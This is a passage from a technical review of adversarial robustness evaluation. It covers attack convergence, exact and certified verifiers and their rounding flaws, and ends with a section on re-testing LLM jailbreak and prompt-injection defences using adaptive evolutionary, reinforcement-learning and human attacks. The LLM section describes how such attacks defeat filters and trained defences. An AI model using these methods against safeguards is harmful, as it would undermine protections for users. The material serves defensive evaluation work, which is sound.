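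If the first search had found the smallest adversarial change for every image, an attack with a budget of 0.8 times the change it found should have failed on all of them. The attack succeeded on about 2% of images for ℓ1.5 and 7% for ℓ8, so the first search had missed a closer adversarial example for those images.

PWCF does not claim to find the global optimum, and its convergence measures cannot reveal a loss that is inconsistent with the defence.

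### Simpler attacks with convergence proofs

For ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, evaluators don't need a general-purpose solver to measure convergence. The Frank-Wolfe method, an old alternative to projection, provides a measure at almost no extra cost. At each step it finds the allowed perturbation that the gradient predicts will raise the loss most, then moves part of the way there. For an ℓ∞ budget the update is

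δ_new = (1 − γ) · δ + γ · ε · sign(g),

where g is the gradient of the loss and γ is between 0 and 1. If a pixel has changed by 0.01, the budget is 0.03, g is positive and γ is 0.5, the new change is 0.02. The result is a weighted average of two allowed perturbations, so it never leaves the budget.

The predicted gain from moving the whole way is called the Frank-Wolfe gap. For ℓ∞, it equals the first-order stationarity score described earlier. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) explains that the gap is also zero at stationary points under other distances, such as ℓ2. An evaluator could compute the gap at the end of an ordinary PGD run.

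*A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proves that a version of Frank-Wolfe with momentum converges at a rate of 1/√T after T steps, so a result ten times more precise may take a hundred times as many steps. The 2020 paper cites a faster rate of 1/T for budgets with a suitably curved boundary, but notes that this rate doesn't hold for ℓ∞. These proofs assume a smooth loss, which a network with ReLU units does not strictly have.

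Better theory has not always produced stronger attacks. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) compared PGD, plain Frank-Wolfe and two refined versions on three types of model and two datasets. The plain version lowered accuracy the most every time. The refined versions may have done worse because they changed very few pixels.

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) also uses a constrained solver, but for a more complicated threat model. It looks for one small change that fools a model on a whole set of inputs while every altered input obeys extra rules. It adds a quadratic penalty to the constraints to improve convergence, but claims this benefit only near a solution.

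### How much the optimiser matters

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues wrote that the choice of optimiser matters far less than using an iterative attack. They ran their own attacks until they converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. Their view therefore depends on someone checking whether the attack has converged, which PWCF does automatically.

The main evidence for this view comes from Mądry and colleagues, who found that PGD runs from many starting points ended at separate peaks with similar losses. Along a straight line between two such peaks, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. If most networks behave like this, almost any stationary point is nearly as good as the global optimum. PWCF's report of convergence would then be good evidence that it had found a near-optimal attack, but PGD would usually do just as well. If the peaks differ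 greatly in height, PGD may well miss the best one, but PWCF can also converge to a lower one.

PWCF should therefore help most when the peaks are similar but slow to reach, so that an attack with a fixed limit stops before reaching one. The original evaluation of the ensemble diversity defence seems to have failed this way, although Auto-PGD later broke that defence without a convergence test. Peaks with similar losses can still differ in whether they fool the classifier. If one has a margin loss of −0.01 and another has +0.01, only the second fools it, which may be why combining solvers still breaks a few more images.

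A large independent comparison gives a clearer picture of how much the optimiser matters. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Each attack could run the network forwards or backwards at most 2,000 times per image, roughly 1,000 ordinary steps. To score an attack, they plotted robust accuracy against the budget and measured the area A under the curve. They then pooled all the attacks, kept the smallest successful change for each image, and measured the area A* under that curve. The score is

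(ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*),

where ρ is the accuracy without an attack and ε₀ is the budget at which the pooled attacks break every image. If ρ is 0.9, ε₀ is 0.1, A* is 0.030 and A is 0.036, the score is 0.054/0.060, or 90%.

Cinà and colleagues call this score "optimality", but it compares an attack with the best known result, because nobody knows the true optimum. If a defence prevents all 102 implementations from finding its adversarial examples, an attack can still score 100%.

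For ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the targeted and untargeted versions of Auto-PGD scored 97.6% and 97.5%. An iterative attack closely related to PGD scored 94.6%, and the one-step gradient sign attack scored 62.9%. This fits the 2018 view fairly well, since going from one iteration to many changed the score much more than switching between the better iterative attacks. Under ℓ1, PDPGD, which uses a primal-dual method for constrained optimisation, scored highest at 93.2%, just ahead of Auto-PGD at 90.9%. No attack scored 100% on average, so even the best ones missed some of the smallest changes that others found.

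Nearly all of the top-ranked attacks normalised the gradient so that its size did not determine the size of the step, and none used a fixed step size. Momentum and similar refinements were much less common.

Differences between implementations of the same attack could be far larger than differences between good optimisers. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD's score fell from 90.9% to about 26% in the ART library's version, which used five random starts instead of one and so ran out of computation before trying smaller budgets. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, the original code scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%. Much of that gap is probably because the original used cross-entropy by default and the other version used the DLR loss.

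PWCF does not appear among the best or worst attacks in AttackBench, and the benchmark's limit on computation would be a problem for it. In its experiments on finding the smallest adversarial change on CIFAR-10, PWCF could take ten runs of 50 steps and then another 4,000 steps. At one forward and one backward pass per step, that is about 9,000 passes, more than four times what AttackBench allows.

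With limited computation, an evaluator has to choose between a few long runs and many short ones. Kungurtsev and colleagues point out that many short, imprecise runs can find a much better optimum than a few precise ones. In the one-pixel example, a single run from the original picture fails however long it lasts, while ten runs of ten steps each from random points, with a step size of 0.1, would succeed about 98.5% of the time. A sensible compromise for the usual distances would be to run many short attacks, compute the Frank-Wolfe gap at the end of each, and run more steps only on images where no attack has succeeded and the gap is still large.

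## Exact solvers and certificates

An attack can converge to a local maximum of the loss and miss an adversarial example elsewhere within the perturbation budget. A complete verifier avoids this problem by accounting for every allowed perturbation. Given enough time, it either returns an adversarial example or proves that none exists within the budget. In the earlier hypothetical evaluation of 1,000 images, it could have settled all 80 undecided images.

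### Writing a network as constraints

Most of a ReLU network is linear, so the difficulty comes from the units that switch on and off. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) write the whole network as a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

Take one ReLU unit with input x and output y = max(x, 0), and suppose that x always lies between −1 and 2. The program describes the unit with an extra variable a, which acts as a switch:

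y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ x + (1 − a), y ≤ 2a, a is 0 or 1.

- **If a = 0,** the last inequality becomes y ≤ 0. Together with y ≥ 0 this gives y = 0, and y ≥ x then allows only inputs of zero or less. The remaining constraint, y ≤ x + 1, holds because x is never below −1.
- **If a = 1,** the third constraint becomes y ≤ x. Together with y ≥ x this gives y = x, and y ≥ 0 then allows only inputs of zero or more. The remaining constraint, y ≤ 2, holds because x is never above 2.

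So the constraints allow exactly the points on the ReLU's graph. For general bounds l ≤ x ≤ u, with l < 0 < u, the two upper limits are y ≤ x − l(1 − a) and y ≤ ua.

The evaluator adds the limits on each pixel and the condition that some wrong-class logit is larger than the correct-class logit. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, the pixel values form an adversarial example. If it shows that no such values exist, the image is robust within those pixel limits.

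Exact solvers don't use the gradient of the loss, so gradient masking doesn't affect them. The quantised pixel on which PGD failed would be easy for an exact solver, because between 0.55 and 0.65 the pixel can round to only two levels, and checking both reveals the adversarial example.

Once each unit's switch is fixed, the problem is an ordinary linear program. But each undecided unit doubles the number of cases, so k undecided units can produce 2ᵏ cases.

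A unit needs no switch if its input can't change sign within the budget. The unit is always off if u is zero or less, and always on if l is zero or more. In one MNIST network with 4,804 units and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues could fix all but about 121 units for the average image. That still leaves 2¹²¹ possible cases, or about 3 × 10³⁶.

### Branch and bound

Solvers use branch and bound to avoid checking most of these cases. The method begins by letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a single linear program. This relaxed problem includes everything the network can do and some things it can't. In the unit above, an input of 0 with a = 1/3 permits an output of up to 2/3, although the real output is 0.

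The highest margin loss in the relaxed problem is therefore at least as high as the true maximum. If this relaxed maximum is below zero, the image is robust and the solver can stop. Otherwise the solver picks a switch, creates one branch with a = 0 and another with a = 1, and bounds each branch. It drops a branch when that branch's bound is below zero, and ends the search if it finds a real adversarial example.

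For example, let y₁ be the output of the unit above, let y₂ be the output of a second ReLU unit that receives x + 0.5, and let the margin loss be y₁ − y₂ − 0.1. In the relaxed problem the loss can reach about 0.23, at x = −0.5 with y₁ = 1/3 and y₂ = 0. Because this bound is above zero, it does not prove robustness, so the solver branches on the first unit. If that unit is off, y₁ is 0 and the loss is at most −0.1. If it is on, y₁ equals x and y₂ is x + 0.5, so the loss is −0.6. The loss is below zero in both cases, so the proof needs only two cases instead of four.

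Exact solvers run much faster with tight bounds on each unit's input. Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough bounds by simple arithmetic, then compute tighter ones only where the rough bounds leave a unit undecided. They also compute the bounds for the small region around each image. When they used bounds for all possible images instead, the average time per image on one network rose from 3.5 seconds to 58 seconds.

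The total size of a network says little about how long verification takes:

| Network | ℓ∞ budget | Units | Undecided units (average) | Wrong labels ruled out early (average, of 9) | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| MNIST, same design, trained on PGD examples | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
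| MNIST, one hidden layer, trained with a different provable bound | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual network, trained for provable robustness | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15 s |

The smallest network was the hardest for the solver, which reached its limit of 20 minutes per image on about 16% of the test set, compared with 0.31% for the largest network. However, the largest network's accuracy on unmodified images was only 27%.

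### How close attacks come to the exact answer

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used an exact solver, Reluplex, to measure how close an attack came to finding the smallest change that would fool a network. They trained an MNIST network with three layers of 24 hidden units, small enough for Reluplex to handle, and made a second version with adversarial training. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on ten images, targeting each of the nine wrong labels, and then used Reluplex to check whether a smaller change would work. They repeatedly halved the range of possible sizes until they had found the size of the smallest successful change to within 0.001.

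Under ℓ∞, the solver finished 38 of the 90 searches on the ordinary network, where the attack's changes averaged 0.042 and the smallest possible changes averaged 0.038. On the adversarially trained network, it finished 81 searches, and the corresponding averages were 0.211 and 0.193. On both networks, the smallest possible change was on average about 12% smaller than the attack's, so the attack was close to optimal. In many instances, however, the attack's change could have been 30% or 40% smaller.

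Carlini and colleagues traced the large gaps to gradient descent settling in a local minimum. When they first moved the image a small step towards the exact answer, the attack found that answer. Small steps in random directions didn't help much. This suggests that random restarts may not fix the problem, since the attack needed a step in a direction it had no way to compute.

The same experiment gave a rare proof that a defence worked. On the 35 searches that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average smallest change from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can change that result for those images and targets, but it covers only a tiny network and the cases the solver could finish. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, calls the study the first serious attempt to calculate exact robustness, and notes that the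 solver was too slow for large networks.

Tjeng and colleagues made their solver fast enough to run on the full MNIST test set and compared it with PGD. Accuracies are percentages, and a range means the solver ran out of time on some images.

| Network | ℓ∞ budget | No attack | Under PGD | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 0.1 | 98.11 | 95.89 | 95.62 |
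| Same design, trained for 0.2 | 0.2 | 95.77 | 90.46 | 89.32 |
| Same design, trained for 0.3 | 0.3 | 88.60 | 77.30 | 74.21 |
| Same design, trained for 0.4 | 0.4 | 73.87 | 60.78 | 51.02 |
| MNIST, fully connected, trained on PGD examples | 0.1 | 95.98 | 90.97 | 90.26 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 2/255 | 60.86 | 51.77 | 49.80–50.16 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, trained for provable robustness | 8/255 | 27.07 | 23.48 | 22.40–22.71 |

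The gap is 0.27 points in the first row and almost ten points in the fourth. At a budget of 0.4, PGD found an adversarial example for only about 57% of the correctly classified images that had one, compared with 89% at 0.1. None of these networks was designed to mask its gradient.

PGD was most likely to miss an existing adversarial example when the image's smallest adversarial perturbation was close to the budget. Tjeng and colleagues attribute this to PGD's random starting point, which must lie in a region from which the gradient leads to an adversarial example. When the nearest adversarial example is just inside the budget, such examples probably occupy only a small part of the allowed set, so few starting points lead to one. This part of their analysis used a single random start per image, so a well-run modern attack would miss fewer.

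The pattern also suggests how a network could look robust without being so, a possibility Tjeng and colleagues point out. Training that pushes the nearest adversarial examples out to a distance just below the budget would make PGD fail more often without changing true robust accuracy.

An attack with many restarts can still miss an adversarial example. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) tested a small convolutional network on a picture of a handwritten eight. They ran PGD for 200 steps from each of ten random starts, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, and the network still classified the worst result as an eight. An exhaustive search found a change within the same budget that made the network classify the picture as a two. A single picture can't show how common such cases are, but the PGD attack was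 thorough by the standards of the time.

It is only partly clear why PGD misses these examples. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, identify three causes that also affect ordinary networks. The cross-entropy loss can be so close to zero that its gradient is useless. ReLU and pooling units can switch during a step, so the gradient no longer describes how the network behaves on the altered image. Finally, PGD needs more steps on some networks.

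They repaired the attack by aiming at the second most likely class, using smooth stand-ins for the switching units when computing gradients, and choosing starting points where the gradient changes quickly. They then tested both versions on four networks trained for provable robustness:

| Test set and ℓ∞ budget | Proved robust | Under PGD | Under repaired PGD | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
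| MNIST, 0.4 | 52.40% | 54.96% | 54.09% | 34% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 75.81% | 78.96% | 77.35% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 49.80% | 51.76% | 51.18% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 22.40% | 23.49% | 22.86% | 58% |

The repairs therefore account for between 30% and 58% of the gap. In the first row the proved figure is exact, so the remaining 1.69 points are all images with adversarial examples that the repaired attack missed. The attacks used only 50 gradient computations per start on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10, so longer runs might have found some of these examples.

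### Bound propagation

An incomplete verifier saves time by computing an upper bound on the margin loss instead of finding the exact maximum. If the bound is below zero, the image is certainly robust, but if it is above zero, the image may or may not be robust.

Interval bound propagation is the simplest method of this kind. It gives each value in the network a lower and an upper bound and carries both from layer to layer. For a linear layer with weights W and offsets b, it is convenient to work with the centre μ and half-width r of each interval:

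μ_new = Wμ + b, r_new = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The new bounds are μ_new − r_new and μ_new + r_new. A ReLU unit is easier still, because it never reverses the order of two values, so the method applies the unit to each bound separately.

In the two-unit example, x lies between −1 and 2, so y₁ lies between 0 and 2 and y₂ lies between 0 and 2.5. These ranges give an upper bound of 2 − 0 − 0.1 = 1.9 on the margin loss y₁ − y₂ − 0.1, whereas the true maximum is −0.1. The bound is loose because it combines the largest y₁ with the smallest y₂, which can't occur at the same x. These errors can grow with every layer. The relaxed linear program includes x as a variable and gave a much tighter bound of 0.23, but it takes longer to solve.

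Loose bounds can make a robust network look fragile. Tjeng and colleagues compared bounds from several incomplete verifiers with exact results on small MNIST networks that had no special training. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the largest radius that any of these verifiers could certify was on average less than half the true radius.

Gowal and colleagues found that training can tighten the bounds. Their method takes the worst logits the intervals allow, with the right class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound, and penalises the network if those logits give a wrong answer. The budget starts at zero and grows slowly, because training is unstable otherwise. Computing the intervals takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

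| Test set and ℓ∞ budget | No attack | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.34% | 93.88% | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 70.16% | 54.91% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.49% | 34.77% | 32.04% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 15.96% | 9.12% | 6.13% |

The certified figures in the first three rows come from an exact solver with a time limit, and Gowal and colleagues counted unresolved images as failures. Interval bounds alone certified almost as many images on MNIST (91.79%) and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (31.56%), but only 44.12% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The ImageNet network, with 1.8 million hidden units, was too large for the exact solver, so its figure comes from interval bounds alone.

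These networks can be verified because their designers trained them to be verifiable. This training lowers their ordinary accuracy, which is below 50% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

A higher certified robust accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean a more robust network. Tjeng and colleagues took the 500-unit network that had been hard to verify and set most of its smallest weights to zero. Its certified accuracy rose from 69.19% to 81.74% because the network was easier to verify and the solver ran out of time on far fewer images. But the solver found adversarial examples for slightly more images than before, 15.03% instead of 14.36%.

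### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, another way to certify robustness, treats the network as a black box, so it works for designs that are too large or complicated for bound propagation. It classifies many copies of the image, each with its own normally distributed noise added, and returns the most common answer. This procedure is a new classifier, and the certificate applies to it instead of to the original network.

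Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₀ the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p₁ the probability of the runner-up. Moving the image by an ℓ2 distance d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. However the network divides up the space of images, this shift can't reduce the first probability below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) − d/σ),

or raise the second above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + d/σ). Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The label can't change until these two limits meet, at the radius

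r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₀) − Φ⁻¹(p₁)).

With σ = 0.5, p₀ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. At a distance of 0.5, the top label still has a probability of at least 61%.

The exact values of p₀ and p₁ are unknown, so the procedure estimates them from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit for p₀ and upper limit for p₁. The certificate therefore holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.5%, rather than with certainty. The sample size also limits the radius. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, a standard binomial calculation gives a lower limit of 0.9947 for p₀ at that confidence, and the radius is 1.28 for σ = 0.5. If all of 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius rises only to about 1.94.

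The formula gives an ℓ2 guarantee, which becomes weak when converted to ℓ∞. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers every ℓ∞ change of up to about 3/255, well short of the usual 8/255. A real system also has to classify many noisy copies of each input. If it uses only a few to save time, its answer may differ from the certified one.

A smoothing certificate guarantees that the label stays the same near the image the system received, but not that the label is correct. An attacker may already have altered that image. If an altered picture of a cat lies outside the region certified for the original, the system can label it "dog" and issue a valid certificate for that label.

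### Certificates as a guide for attackers

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, use this last fact to build a stronger attack. Their method has two stages:

1. While the classifier is still right, its certificate rules out any adversarial example within some radius of the current picture. The attack therefore takes a step slightly longer than that radius, in a direction that brings the top two classes closer together.
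2. Once the classifier is wrong, the certificate guarantees the same wrong label everywhere within the new radius. The attack can then move almost that far back towards the original picture without losing its success.

If an adversarial example lies at a distance of 2.0 and has a certified radius of 0.3, the attack can move it to just over 1.7 in one step. It then computes a new certificate and repeats.

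On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the new attack's median successful change was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for PGD, and it took about a quarter of the time. On ImageNet, its median was 1.14, compared with 2.05 for PGD, but it succeeded on only 63% of images, compared with 82% for PGD. The medians cover successful attacks only, so part of the gap in medians on ImageNet may come from the new attack failing on harder images.

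Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates give only illusory security when an attacker can see them, and recommend keeping them secret. This seems too strong, because every adversarial example their attack finds lies outside the certified region, where the certificate guarantees nothing. The attack is still useful to an evaluator, because the true distance to the nearest adversarial example must lie between the certified radius and the distance to the example the attack finds. On CIFAR-10, the median example was 56% further away than the certified radius. A better attack or a better certificate could narrow this gap.

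### The reach of current verifiers

The strongest general-purpose verifiers now combine the methods above. They bound each branch with fast bound propagation, usually on graphics processors, and split undecided units only where those bounds are inconclusive. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares such tools on shared networks under time limits. α,β-CROWN, a verifier of this type, ranked first every year from 2021 to 2025.

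Certified accuracy has improved more slowly than the tools. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2024), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, reached about 63% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, up from 50% for Gowal and colleagues' network. At 8/255 they reached about 35%, three points more than in 2018. The Carmon model from 2019 keeps almost 60% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The difference may include both robustness that nobody can yet prove and adversarial examples that nobody has found.

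Exact verification is NP-complete, so faster tools can't remove the underlying difficulty. When a complete verifier reaches its time limit, it leaves the image undecided, just as an incomplete one can. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Silva and Najafirad, 2020) describes the choice as one between exact solutions and methods that scale.

Many of the defences that misled earlier evaluators would also be hard to verify. Tjeng and colleagues' method requires piecewise-linear layers. Diffusion purification runs a large network many times and adds fresh noise, so its defenders can't simply pass it to such a solver.

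### What a proof covers

Silva and Najafirad note that a certificate holds against any attack inside the threat model. The guarantee doesn't extend to attacks outside that model, so a proof for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 doesn't cover a rotated picture, a sticker on a road sign or a change of 9/255.

The proof also covers only the function given to the verifier. An evaluator who verified a classifier without its guided denoiser would get a correct proof about the wrong system, much as the original attack on that defence succeeded against the wrong model. An exact solver would not have corrected a mistaken definition of success, such as counting a "spare cat" label as an error.

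### When the verifier is wrong

Proofs about neural networks usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format can't store that many digits. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. A ReLU unit that receives the result could therefore be off or on depending on the order of the operations.

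Such errors have produced false proofs. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for images on which rounding made a complete verifier's answer wrong, and found adversarial examples within budgets that the verifier had declared safe. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, designed networks with hidden behaviour that Tjeng and colleagues' verifier failed to detect.

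One response is to round every bound outwards, so that the interval always contains the exact result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this is not enough for deployed networks. The bounds contain what the network would output in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network's output can depend on the number format and on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which may vary between runs. They built networks that detect these features and change their behaviour accordingly, and all the verifiers they tested gave wrong answers about these networks.

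These networks were built to deceive, and an ordinary network is much less likely to contain such large cancelling numbers. The result matters most when the network's supplier has a reason to want a false certificate. For an ordinary network, the main danger is an image whose margin is so close to zero that a small rounding error determines the answer. A verifier can reduce that risk by requiring the bound on the margin loss to be below zero by more than the expected rounding error.

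Ordinary programming mistakes can also produce false proofs, and they can be hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer on difficult cases. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adapts the planted-example test for attacks to verifiers, using networks trained to have known adversarial examples that common attacks have trouble finding. A verifier that declares such a case robust must contain an error, and the test exposed bugs in established tools. An evaluator can also run strong attacks on the images that a verifier has proved robust, since a single valid adversarial example among them shows that the proof, or the model it describes, is wrong.

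## Evaluating defences for language models

Attacks and proofs for image classifiers rely on a limit on how far the attacker can change the image, a gradient to follow and a label that shows whether the attack worked. Language models have none of these in the same form, but people test their defences in much the same way, by attacking them and counting how many attacks succeed.

Most of these defences aim to stop jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model does something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the model acts against the user's interests.

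### How text changes the problem

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can change a pixel by as little as 1/255 but can only replace a token with a different token. The gradient predicts the effect of tiny changes to the numbers that represent a token, and replacing the token changes those numbers much more. The search space is also enormous, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens.

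The best-known gradient attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps, then runs the model to see which ones help. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note that GCG needs 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise a 20-token string. They call gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text.

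Attacks on language models usually have no perturbation budget. Someone who emails an AI agent can write anything, so the threat model specifies where the attacker can write and what they can see, but seldom how much they may change. This removes one way to check whether an attack failed because it was faulty. An image attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, so if it fails, the attack is probably at fault. But no email should make an agent send its user's files to a stranger, so an attack on the agent may fail because no successful attack exists.

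An attack's success is also harder to check. If the attacker wants an agent to take a particular action, a program can look for that action. For a jailbreak, evaluators have to decide whether an answer is harmful, and they often use another language model to do this. *PIArena* (2026), an evaluation platform for prompt injection, uses a language model to judge whether the attack succeeded and, for some defences, whether the defence removed the injected text. Such a judge can miss successful attacks or count failed ones as successes, so measured robustness can be higher or lower than the true value.

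### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr and colleagues argue that the field had forgotten the lessons of adversarial examples. Many papers tested their defences on a fixed list of known attack prompts, or ran a general-purpose attack with little computation and without adapting it to the defence. The team re-tested twelve defences chosen to cover a wide range of techniques. The twelve are therefore not a random sample, and neither are the thirteen image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020.

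The attacks came from four families, and all of them repeat the same loop of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the best candidates and refining them:

- **Gradient-based search.** The team used GCG, and only against one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model writes the attacks, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever scores well. It ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each case.
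- **Evolutionary search.** One language model rewrites the most promising attempts, and another gives each result a score from 1 to 10. The limit was 800 queries per case.
- **Human red-teaming.** People try to break the defence by hand.

They did not run every attack on every defence. For each one they picked the attack that seemed most likely to work.

A simple record of success or failure doesn't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure, so the evolutionary search needed a second model to grade partial progress. Graded scores can also mislead. Against StruQ, one of the twelve defences, the reinforcement-learning attacker scored highly by exploiting language models' tendency to repeat text, so its high scores were not evidence about the defence. Image attacks with an inconsistent loss have the same problem. The team checked all their successful attacks by hand to rule it out.

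They also assumed that the attacker has a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. They argue that a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours lacks the kind of security that cryptography offers. One could object that forcing attackers to use more computing power has practical value. In this case the assumption hardly mattered. Across the defences and models in the evolutionary search, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, excluding cases where the search failed.

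The table gives attack success rates, so a higher rate means a weaker defence. AgentDojo is a set of simulated tasks in which an agent uses tools such as email and a calendar. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests.

| Defence | How it works | Tested on | Fixed or weak attack | Source of that figure | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off untrusted text so that the model treats it as data | AgentDojo | 28% | Re-run | 99% |
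| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | AgentDojo | 21% | Re-run | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | HarmBench | 0% | Original | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | HarmBench | 8% | Original | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Alpaca instructions | 62% | Original | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | AgentDojo | 2% | Original | 96% |
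| Protect AI | Filters text with a classifier | AgentDojo | 15% | Re-run | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters text with a classifier | AgentDojo | 26% | Re-run | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a classifier | AgentDojo | 0% | Re-run | 71% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | AgentDojo | 28% | Re-run | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | OpenPromptInject | 0% | Original | 80% |
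| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | AgentDojo | 0% | Re-run | 89% |

The fifth column matters because the study's main chart, which Willison (2025) describes bar by bar in *New prompt injection papers*, presents all the weak-attack figures as coming from the original evaluations, but seven of the twelve match the team's own runs of a fixed AgentDojo attack. The chart also gives 0% for Model Armor, where the detailed results give 28%. "Original" in the table means that the study attributes the figure to the defence's own evaluation. The rise from near zero to near 100% is therefore well supported for RPO, Circuit Breakers and MetaSecAlign, but Spotlighting and PromptGuard already let through more than a quarter of the fixed attacks, and StruQ more than half. The Data Sentinel figure also differs from the others because it measures how accurately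 the model performed the attacker's task.

Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the figures across defences, because they followed each defence's own test procedure and used different attacks and models. Even on AgentDojo they used only 80 cases, so a difference of five percentage points amounts to four cases.

A defence's effect is clearer when compared with results for the same model without it. Without a defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 30% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model used for most of the AgentDojo results, and the evolutionary search succeeded in all of them. Spotlighting lowered these rates only to 28% and 99%. PIGuard helped more, lowering the search's success rate to 71%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

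Results on GPT-5 Mini show how a fixed attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. The fixed attack never succeeded against this model, with or without a defence, so any defence tested this way would have received a perfect score. The evolutionary search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence and 47% with Spotlighting. This gap doesn't fit the team's statement that prompting defences offer no improvement over the undefended model. The team expects that a larger budget would raise the success rate against GPT-5 Mini. Some of the gap may also be chance, because they ran the search only once per case and its results vary a lot between runs.

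Knowing how the defence worked also helped the attacker. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and in 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

The study left out defences that set an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the study's attacks could not succeed in most of the selected cases.

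### People as attackers

Humans are still often better than programs at attacking language models, whereas a short program beats any human at attacking image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. The participants beat every challenge. They could watch the agent's actions, but they saw only a pseudonym for the model and did not know whether a defence was active.

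On the 29 cases that the contest shared with the evolutionary search, the participants together succeeded on all of them and the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the humans, since up to several hundred people worked on each case while the search had one run. Three participants attempted all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded on 75%, only about two cases more than the search, and the search beat the other two.

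A contest is good for showing that a defence can fail, because one successful attack is enough, but much worse for measuring how strong the defence is. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, PromptGuard appeared to raise the share from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter is unlikely to help the attacker that much, so the rates probably depend on who took part in each challenge and how often they resubmitted a text that worked.

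Anyone who proposes a defence can at least try to break it by hand. Nasr and colleagues recommend this, along with releasing defences in a form that others can easily attack.

### Re-tests in 2026

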